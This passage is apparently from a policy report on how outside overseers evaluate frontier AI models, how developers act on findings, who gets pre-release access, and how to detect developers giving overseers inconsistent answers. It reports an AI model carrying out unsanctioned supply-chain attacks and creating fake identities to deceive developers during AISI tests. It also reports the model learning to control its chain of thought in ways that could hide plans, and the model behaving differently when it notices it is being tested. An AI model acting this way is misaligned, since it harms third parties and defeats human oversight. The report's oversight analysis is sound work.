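| SecureBio | Biology | Longer biology tasks; a lower refusal rate than OpenAI's tests suggested | Virology questions |
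| Irregular | Hacking | New flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases | A large rise in hacking ability |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions that hijack the model | Success rate when an attacker has 15 attempts: 8.5% | Improvement over the previous model |
| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria | The search for jailbreaks |

AISI made the most important separate discovery. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the challenge with malicious actions such as supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. It sometimes created fake identities to deceive the software's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took malicious actions beyond the challenge in 2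 of 500 runs.

OpenAI's most similar test also gave Astra very hard hacking problems. OpenAI planted vulnerable services near the intended target to see whether the model would attack them as a shortcut, and Astra never did. An overseer who had only this result could have concluded that the model stays within its limits under pressure. OpenAI judged Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas AISI found Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be correct because the tests differ. AISI also cautions that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and that nobody yet knows how much this influenced its actions.

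AISI also found separately that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's chain of thought were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. Customers can see only these summaries, so outsiders who rely on them to monitor the model would have little to read.

Other tests mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI and AISI both measured whether Astra could follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought, an ability that could help a model hide its plans. AISI found that Astra followed them in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures, for chains of thought of a certain length, were 61% and 16%. Both organizations found a large increase, although their percentages differed. Because this ability weakens one of the main ways of supervising the model, the second measurement was probably still worthwhile.

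Running the same virology questions twice is harder to justify. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions from SecureBio about fixing laboratory problems, and the model scored 56%. SecureBio reported 58% on its virology test, excluding questions the model refused. Both scores are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, which is roughly what a strong human expert scores. The second run could therefore hardly have changed the decision to treat the model as dangerous in biology.

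SecureBio's other work was more useful. It gave the model longer tasks, such as rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, and tested whether the safeguards worked. The safeguarded version refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. In OpenAI's own tests, the model's responses scored 99.8% for safety on the most severe biological requests and 97% on those with both harmful and legitimate uses. SecureBio may have a different standard for what the model should refuse, but an overseer would want to know that the results differ and ask OpenAI to explain why.

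OpenAI's own hacking tests revealed more than the outside ones. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts let the model work for much longer, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. It broke into the official release of a widely used browser after 41 hours in total and exploited a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. An overseer who trusted only the independent test would have underestimated the model. Outside evaluations can add to a developer's tests but can't safely replace them.

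The four unnamed firms show why the number of testers can mislead. All four looked for jailbreaks, and none found one severe enough to count. If each had an independent 0.6 chance of finding an existing jailbreak, all four would miss it less than 3% of the time. But OpenAI gave them the same kind of access and judged their results by the same criteria, so their errors are probably correlated. OpenAI, which could also use the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies in its own search, did find new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and added protections against them. It may have applied a less strict standard to its own findings than to those of the outside firms. Even so, giving one of the four firms deeper access might have been more useful than hiring a fifth.

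Several testers also needed more time. Apollo could read the model's chain of thought for only two of its three days. At the two highest effort settings, Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in 41% and 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was therefore little evidence about whether the model was well behaved. AISI could not finish its tests of how well people can monitor the model during long tasks. Giving Apollo and AISI time to finish would probably have been a better use of resources than repeating the virology questions.

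A second evaluation can be valuable even when it finds nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so METR's agreement makes it more believable.

### Whether developers act on the findings

Finding a flaw prevents harm only if somebody fixes it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper et al., Belfer Center, 2026) looks for public evidence of how companies respond to outside evaluations. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Of those findings, 211 described a problem with an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard by the standards of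 developers' own safety frameworks.

The researchers classed 179 of these problems as significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly said it was responding to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 problems, and only one case involved binding action.

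The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. AISI and CAISI have found problems in unreleased models that developers then corrected, and much of that work is private. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about security flaws. Still, an overseer can't assume that a finding will lead to a fix, and outsiders usually have no way to check.

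Whether a second evaluation is worth its cost depends partly on how often the developer acts on findings. In the earlier example, the second evaluator with correlated errors was worth $12 million because detection always prevented the damage. If the developer acted on only 14% of findings, the share with a documented response, the benefit would fall to about $1.7 million, less than the $2 million cost. The true rate is probably higher, but this pessimistic case illustrates that the developer's response can matter more than the number of evaluators. With one evaluator and a 14% response rate, the expected saving is $8.4 million. Adding a second evaluator raises it to about $10 million, while persuading the developer to act on half of the first evaluator's findings raises it to $30 million.

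An overseer can often achieve more by following up on an existing finding than by commissioning another evaluation. It could ask the developer to state in writing what it changed and by what date, or why it changed nothing. OpenAI published AISI's supply-chain finding in the Astra system card but did not name any safeguard it had added in response. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

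Verifying a claim may require repeating a test. While preparing to release GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's cyber safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version to check this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A repeat of AISI's test would look like a duplicate in an inventory of requests, but the safeguards had changed since the first test and AISI did not know whether the new ones worked.

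## Setting the order in which overseers get access before release

Pre-release access lets an overseer test a model before the developer offers it to customers or the public, while the developer can still fix a flaw, add a safeguard or postpone the launch. After release, the developer can usually only update a model that people already use, and it can't reliably do even that if anyone can download the model's weights. In December 2026, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a conference, "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026). Several overseers want access in the same few weeks, so someone has to decide the order in which they get it.

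### Testing in turn, at the same time or together

If overseers test one after another, the developer needs only one team of engineers to support them, and fewer outsiders have access to the model at once. The developer can also fix a flaw that one overseer finds and let the next overseer check the fix. The last overseer bears most of the disadvantages. If earlier tests overrun and the launch date stays the same, it has less time to test. It may also receive a different version of the model from the one the others tested, which makes the results hard to compare.

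If all the overseers start on the same day, they finish much sooner than if they took turns. They test the same version, unless the developer changes it partway through, and each reaches its conclusions before seeing anyone else's. But the developer has to support several teams at once and may receive several reports of the same flaw. Nobody checks the fixes unless the schedule includes time for a retest.

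In a joint test, overseers plan and run one set of tests together, as the American and British institutes did in 2024. The developer arranges access only once. The overseers have to agree on what to test and share their results, which is difficult if one government classifies its findings. They also tend to miss the same flaws because they use the same method.

A developer can combine these arrangements. For example, all the overseers could measure a model's abilities at the same time, and one or two of them could come back for a week to check the final safeguards.

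### A worked timetable

Suppose the US government takes the full 30 days that the June 2026 executive order allows, private evaluators working under the EU code of practice get 20 business days (about 28 calendar days), and AISI gets 14 days. The last two figures are planning assumptions, and real tests can be much shorter. For example, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

| Arrangement | US government | Private evaluators | AISI | Last test ends |
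|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | Days 1–30 | Days 31–58 | Days 59–72 | Day 72 |
| One after another, with a launch on day 45 | Days 1–30 | Days 31–45 | No time left | Day 45 |
| All at once | Days 1–30 | Days 1–28 | Days 1–14 | Day 30 |
| US government starts a week early | Days 1–30 | Days 8–35 | Days 8–21 | Day 35 |

Testing in turn takes 42 days longer than testing all at once, which is a long time at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). With a 72-day queue, Sol and Luna would have joined it long before AISI could start testing Astra.

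A developer under commercial pressure would probably launch before all the overseers had finished testing, so the order would determine who gets to test at all. If it launched on day 45, the private evaluators would get 15 of their 28 days and AISI would get none. If AISI went second instead, it would get its full 14 days, but the private evaluators would get only one day.

The 30-day schedule leaves no time to fix flaws. If the developer then spent a week fixing them and the overseers spent another week checking the fixes, the model would be ready on day 44, still four weeks before the end of the queue. Giving the US government a week's head start would add only five days to the 30-day schedule, because the other tests would mostly run alongside the government's.

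### Who got access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model to a small group of partners, and AISI tested the version called Claude Mythos Preview. EU bodies had no access, although Europeans use much of the same software as Americans and would be exposed to the same flaws.

European politicians objected. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Anthropic turned down a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, saying it had received too little notice. Around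 the start of June, it agreed in principle to give ENISA access.

The US government was meanwhile taking more control over who could use the strongest models. On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting a release at the government's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited release of its strongest cyber model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Stan, citing Bloomberg, noted that the government had at one point blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. That could explain part of ENISA's wait, since Anthropic could not have kept its promise during the block.

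In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which companies and organisations could have the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration did not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, because a government can let a company decide when to release a model and still tell it who may have early access.

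In September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got Astra within about a week of its launch, but did not get a Mythos model until five months after Anthropic's first announcement. The Next Web says the Commission has not disclosed whether political pressure led Anthropic to give access. Anthropic also had another reason to cooperate, because the AI Act's rules on the most capable models had become enforceable on 2 August and the Commission had said it would seek access if necessary. ENISA received even Astra after the public did, which was late by AISI's standards and meant it could not ask for changes before the launch.

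AISI's position worsened just as ENISA's improved. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. People in Britain feared that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models.

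Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers are "American companies" and that the White House had applied the same policy to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

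The White House's account leaves some questions open. If the policy applied to every new frontier model, it must have allowed AISI to test GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI published AISI's results in Astra's system card. The US government may have finished its own review of Astra early, or it may have applied the policy more strictly to Anthropic. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for caution, since it had paused some outside cyber tests after AI agents took unauthorised actions during an AISI test.

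The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, and that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US government and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times.

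*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 32 days, counting from 9 September. Both periods are longer than the 14 days assumed for AISI's whole test, so a model could have gone from first access to launch without AISI seeing it.

### Which version each overseer received

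Saying that an overseer "has access" to a model leaves unclear what the overseer can test, because a developer can supply the same model with its safeguards on or off, with or without internet access, and with more or less computing power for each task. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could do with the model, while testing without them shows what someone could do after stealing it or getting around the safeguards.

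AISI has tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. The Next Web reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing, and that the restricted Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. If ENISA has the safeguarded version and finds that it refuses to attack a power company's network, that result would not contradict an AISI report that the model can break into networks. The reports of AISI's restored access in October also do not specify which configurations it received or whether it received Mythos 5.1.

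The gap also makes it hard to judge whether anyone lost much by waiting. ENISA might have received a more capable model in September than AISI had in April, or one so restricted that ENISA could not test for the dangers that worried the European Parliament.

### The security case for letting the home government go first

The American argument for going first starts with what the models can do. Anyone with early access to a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software could use those flaws in an attack. If US officials test the model first, they can repair American systems before more people can break into them. Each additional team of testers adds accounts and computers that a spy might compromise. The US government also has legal authority over the companies and can act quickly on what it finds.

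Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. The risk of theft is a reason to limit access, but it applies mainly to the developers' own computers, where the weights are stored. Testers normally send questions to a model that stays on those computers. A spy who took over an AISI account could misuse the model until somebody noticed, but could not simply copy it.

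Delaying access also weakens security. British hospitals and European banks use much of the same software as American companies, and they stay exposed while their governments wait. Other developers may soon build models with similar abilities, so an ally that waits two months could lose most of its chance to prepare. If the US government keeps AISI out, it also loses information such as AISI's discovery that Astra would attack outside software projects.

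The official's broader reason, that the companies are American, is weaker. It would apply even to a model with no unusual hacking ability, for which the security argument hardly matters. Other countries could also use the same reasoning. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so Britain could ask to see its models first, leaving Google with two governments claiming priority.

Giving the US government a short head start on models with advanced cyber abilities would meet most of the American concern. In the timetable above, a one-week head start delays AISI by seven days and the last test by five. The request that Politico described had no public time limit, and AISI would have had to wait until the US government finished. An open-ended wait could prevent an overseer from testing before the launch.

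### When access depends on goodwill

AISI's reliance on the developers' goodwill caused problems well before the dispute with the White House. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee was concerned in 2024 by reports that AISI could not get access to some models to test them before release, although developers had agreed to such tests at Britain's AI summit the year before.

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides who sees a model, unless its home government decides for it. Stan describes the White House's message in September as a request, while Butcher calls it an order. The legal difference is large, but a company whose release the government recently blocked has good reason to treat a request as an order. AISI was not part of that exchange and could only lobby through its own ministers.

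An overseer in this position has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if it requests a demanding test or writes a damaging report. AISI doesn't seem to have given in to that pressure, since its findings on Astra and Mythos 5 embarrassed both developers. But the incentive remains, and outsiders would struggle to tell if AISI had decided not to request a test.

The EU's experience is some evidence that an overseer can press a developer without losing access. European politicians criticised Anthropic publicly, the Commission threatened to use its powers, and ENISA still got the model. This is only one case, though, and the EU has a larger market than Britain and can impose heavy fines under the AI Act. Even the Act may not help the EU obtain a model that a developer offers only to American organisations, because it applies to models that developers put on the European market.

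British politicians disagree about whether to legislate. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. They warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. A research group has also called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*.

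AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the parts he read, the directors warned that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". Those parts did not mention access. Burnham called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. He offered developers AISI's help with evaluations but announced no compulsory testing, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

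On 5 December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, comparing this with safety assessments in aviation and the drug industry. The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that it would be "counterproductive" if Britain passed a law and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). The government instead wants an international agreement, which it hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

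Reynolds's warning is more convincing for a law that slows AI development, which could give companies a reason to avoid Britain, than for a compulsory 14-day test. The test would burden them much less, and if it ran alongside the US government's 30 days, it would not delay the launch. The companies might still dislike the precedent, but OpenAI and Anthropic already do business in the EU, where the Commission can demand access and fine companies that refuse.

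In the stronger version of his argument, Britain requires a test and the US government forbids the developer to share the model. The developer could then obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain. A British law would not remove the American veto, and Britain could lose both the test and its users' access to the model.

The government's plans are not entirely clear. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that ministers added to a cybersecurity bill in October. Smith reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Butcher, describing that month's planned changes to the bill, mentions only stricter requirements for companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. If Smith is right, Britain could gain the power to test models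 without passing the kind of law that Reynolds rejected.

Until Britain has such a power, AISI can ask for better terms in its voluntary agreements. An agreement could guarantee a minimum number of days of access before release, identify the version and safeguards that AISI will test, and require the developer to tell AISI promptly if another government asks it to withhold a model. The US government could separately agree to a deadline for its own review, after which developers could share the model. Neither agreement would prevent another dispute like September's, but the developer would tell AISI about it, so AISI would not have to learn of it from Politico.

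## Detecting selective disclosure and inconsistent answers

A developer can give two overseers the same access to a model but different accounts of it. Selective disclosure means giving one overseer information or access while withholding it from another with a comparable interest. Inconsistent answers are statements to different overseers about the same matter that can't all be true or that create conflicting impressions. An overseer working alone can rarely detect either because it sees only its own correspondence with the developer.

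### Why a developer might give different answers

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models someone who knows a fact that matters to two audiences and can make claims about it to each. The claims are "cheap talk", which means that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them, and that the audiences can't verify them. Each audience then acts on what it believes.

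Suppose a developer knows whether its new model's hacking ability is high or low. A regulator will delay the release if it believes the ability is high, and a defence ministry will buy the model if it believes the same. The sale is worth 5 to the developer if the ability is high but only 1 if it is low, because a disappointed ministry would not renew the contract. A delay costs the developer 3 in either case.

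In private, the developer always tells the regulator "low" to avoid the delay and always tells the ministry "high" to win the sale. Both audiences understand these incentives, so they ignore the claims.

If the developer must make a single statement that both audiences hear, "high" brings both the sale and the delay, while "low" brings neither. The table shows the developer's payoff if both audiences believe the statement.

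| Cost of delay | Statement | Ability is high | Ability is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "High" | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| 3 | "Low" | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | "High" | 5 − 6 = −1 | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| 6 | "Low" | 0 | 0 |

When a delay lowers the developer's payoff by 3, the developer does best by telling the truth, so both audiences can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". It works because the developer is tempted to exaggerate to one audience and to play down the same fact to the other. Their example is a company that wants both a high credit rating and low wage demands. Neither the rating agency nor the union could believe a private claim about profits, but both might believe a public one.

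When a delay costs 6, the developer says "low" whatever the truth, and the public statement is as uninformative as the private ones. With these sale values, the developer is honest only if the delay costs between 1 and 5. If it cost less than 1, the developer would always say "high".

### What follows for shared records

A shared record of a developer's answers can make the developer more honest than it would be in any private meeting, but only if it knows in advance that the overseers will compare its answers. A secret comparison made afterwards might expose a lie but wouldn't have deterred it.

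Shared records also reduce the penalty needed to deter lying. Suppose a developer loses 6 from a delay. If it admits to high ability in a shared record, it loses only 1 overall, so an expected penalty just above 1 makes honesty the better choice. If it admits this privately to the regulator, it loses the full 6, so the expected penalty must exceed 6. If a lie has a one-in-five chance of being detected, the fine would have to exceed 5 with a shared record and 30 without one.

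Sharing can also make an honest developer less forthcoming. Suppose a developer gains 2 if AISI helps it repair a dangerous flaw, but loses 1 in wasted staff time if it reports a flaw that doesn't exist. In private, the developer tells AISI the truth. If a regulator hears the same statement and imposes a delay that sets the developer back 3, reporting a real flaw leaves the developer 1 worse off than denying it, so it says there is no flaw. AISI loses information, and the regulator gains none. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion" and compare it to a letter of recommendation that becomes less frank when its subject can read it.

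The regulator could avoid this by promising to give the developer time to repair a flaw before considering a delay. If the promise reduced the developer's expected loss from reporting the flaw to the regulator below 2, the developer would tell both overseers the truth. Sending every statement straight to an enforcement team would have the opposite effect.

A developer may also prefer to say nothing. If the ministry would buy the model and the regulator would allow the release without hearing anything more, the developer can stay silent and get the sale without the delay. Silence is then worth 5 to the developer if the ability is high and 1 if it is low, compared with 2 and 0 for honesty. If contributing to the shared record were voluntary, developers in this position would decline to comment. Overseers need either to have the power to require an answer or to treat a refusal as a reason for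 concern.

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) tested games of this kind in a laboratory and found some support for the theory. Participants communicated more information in games where the theory allows full honesty than in games where it allows none, and adding a second audience changed what the sender communicated. But the two-level example simplifies the developer's choice. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) gave the sender three possible types instead of two and found cases where private conversations could convey information but no public statement was credible. A developer whose model could have low, moderate or high ability might be in that position, so overseers should keep some private conversations even if they also share a record.

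The model also assumes that nobody can check the claims, but overseers can check many of them by testing the developer's AI systems or reading internal documents. A developer that expects a check has less to gain from lying, so the model applies best to matters outsiders can't easily test, such as how the company uses an AI system internally or what it expects from the next one.

### Innocent reasons for different answers

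Most differences between a developer's answers probably have innocent causes. The table lists the most likely ones and how an overseer can check for each.

| Cause | How it produces different answers | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One overseer asks about an early version and another about the released one | Whether both answers concern the same weights |
| Safeguards | The model refuses a harmful task with safeguards on and completes it with them off | Which safeguards were active |
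| Effort | The model finds more flaws when it has more time, tools or helper agents | The limits on each test |
| Date | The developer learns more between the two answers | What its staff knew on each date |
| Definitions | Two overseers use "serious incident" or "twice as fast" in different senses | Whether the answers still differ under one definition |

If a difference remains after these checks, the overseers should look at whether it helped the developer. In the example above, the developer told the regulator "low" and the buyer "high", as a self-interested company would. A clerical error would be as likely to hurt the company as to help it. There is stronger evidence that the difference was deliberate if internal documents show that the staff who wrote an answer knew it was wrong, or if the developer refuses to correct the record once someone points out the mistake.

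Overseers can avoid a lot of investigation by preventing innocent differences between answers. Suppose they compare 100 pairs of answers, and 5 differ because the developer meant to mislead someone and 30 differ for innocent reasons. Only one in seven of the differences is then deliberate. If better questions prevented 25 of the innocent differences, the overseers would have 10 cases to investigate instead of 35, and half would be deliberate.

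### A procedure for comparing answers

Overseers can prevent many of the innocent differences and make the deliberate ones riskier for the developer in four steps:

1. **Ask a common question.** The overseers agree on the wording, the definitions, the units and the date to which the answer applies. For example, they might ask what share of a named set of hacking challenges the model solved with its cyber safeguards off, and how long it had for each.
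2. **Fix the model's identity.** A commercial name can cover several versions. The developer should supply a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. It should also record the safeguards, tools and computing limits that applied.
3. **Require a declaration of what others were told.** The developer lists the other overseers that have asked about the same matter, states any material difference in its answers or in the access it gave, and explains the reason. A senior officer signs the declaration and updates it when an answer changes.
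4. **Get permission to compare answers.** The developer agrees before the evaluation begins that named overseers may show one another its answers on this subject.

The declaration has a modest precedent in the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that those answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. A declaration about other overseers would add questions to such a checklist.

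The same procedure should cover redactions. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic, which let it see what would be withheld from the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions. Another overseer can use a statement like this to decide whether to request the full evidence.

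Suppose a developer tells AISI that its model solved 60% of the challenges and tells the AI Office that it solved 20%. The identifiers match, but the first result is from a test without safeguards and the second is from a test with them. Both overseers ask for the result without safeguards. If both receive 60%, they close the case. If the AI Office receives 20% again, the overseers show the developer both statements and give it a deadline to explain them. They can then ask for the test records or run the challenges themselves. If the developer can't explain the difference, the AI Office can use its legal powers, and AISI can say in its report which answers it couldn't reconcile.

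Overseers should also compare the developer's answers with what it tells customers and investors. Sales material and stock market filings are often public, so overseers can use them without permission, and they are written for readers who may reward the abilities that worry a regulator.

The procedure can't detect a developer that gives every overseer the same false answer. It might make such deception easier, because the developer has to prepare only one answer to one known question. Each overseer should therefore ask some questions of its own and check some of the answers by testing. Secrecy laws may also prevent a developer from disclosing what it told a government in a classified evaluation. In that case, it should at least say that it is withholding something, if the law allows.

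### Waivers and fines in merger control

Competition authorities have long experience with companies that must answer to several governments at once. When two multinationals merge, they may have to notify authorities in many countries, and each authority has to keep the companies' information confidential. A company can sign a confidentiality waiver, which lets named authorities exchange and discuss its documents. The two American competition agencies publish a model waiver form.

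Companies often sign a waiver because it can speed up the review and make two authorities less likely to demand incompatible remedies. The waiver also makes it harder for a company to describe its market broadly in Washington, where that makes the merger look harmless, and narrowly in Brussels.

A waiver for AI could name the model, the subject and the overseers, exclude weights and trade secrets, and set rules on whether a regulator may use a shared answer as evidence against the developer. Signing would mean fewer repeated questions, but a developer has less reason to sign than a merging company, which usually can't complete its deal until the authorities approve it. A refusal might suggest that the developer's answers to different overseers differ, or that it fears a leak. Farrell and Gibbons raise a similar question, about what a listener should infer when someone says in private what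 he could have said in public, but leave it for work with a richer model.

EU merger rules allow fines for incorrect or misleading information that a company supplies deliberately or negligently. In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million over its purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this. Facebook said that its errors were not intentional. The approval of the merger stood, and the fine was less than 1% of the price Facebook had paid for WhatsApp.

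The General Electric case is closer to the two-audience model. In January 2017 the company told the Commission that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt one. The Commission learned from a third party that General Electric was at the same time offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine, and fined the company €52 million in April 2019.

In both cases, the contradiction emerged from what the company told or offered other people rather than from the Commission's own questions. The fines came two to three years after the misleading answers. An overseer deciding whether to allow a model's release would need to find a contradiction within weeks, which is an argument for requiring the declaration at the start.

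The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for misleading information, compared with 1% under the merger rules. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. AISI and private evaluators cannot impose such penalties.

### What Anthropic said about the speed of its research

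In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to the summary in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace.

Doubled progress matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July has two conditions for reaching it. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to something like faster growth in computing power.

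METR read a private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

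METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low in July, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In effect, METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

The two versions came from the same company at the same time and covered the same subject, so differences in model, date or definition can't explain the gap. They are consistent, because a central estimate below two supports the words "not yet". But the public received the conclusion without the doubt, and could easily have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than its own staff believed. This is a mild case of selective disclosure. In Anthropic's favour, it gave the private version to an outside critic and let that critic publish its disagreement.

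METR's wider investigation had much better access but could publish less of what it saw. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR examined internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

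Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and urged Congress to obtain the full version.

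For an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access and worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions. A developer may be more willing to let an evaluator publish everything when the evaluator has seen less, so a report without redactions isn't necessarily better informed.

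The redactions also mean that other overseers, such as the AI Office, can't tell from the public text whether the hidden evidence supports METR's estimate. However, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and an overseer with legal powers could use it to decide which documents to request.

At the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it was also making statements to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two amended versions of Anthropic's prospectus with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The table lists these documents alongside the August report and METR's findings.

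| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Probably just below two, but plausibly above |
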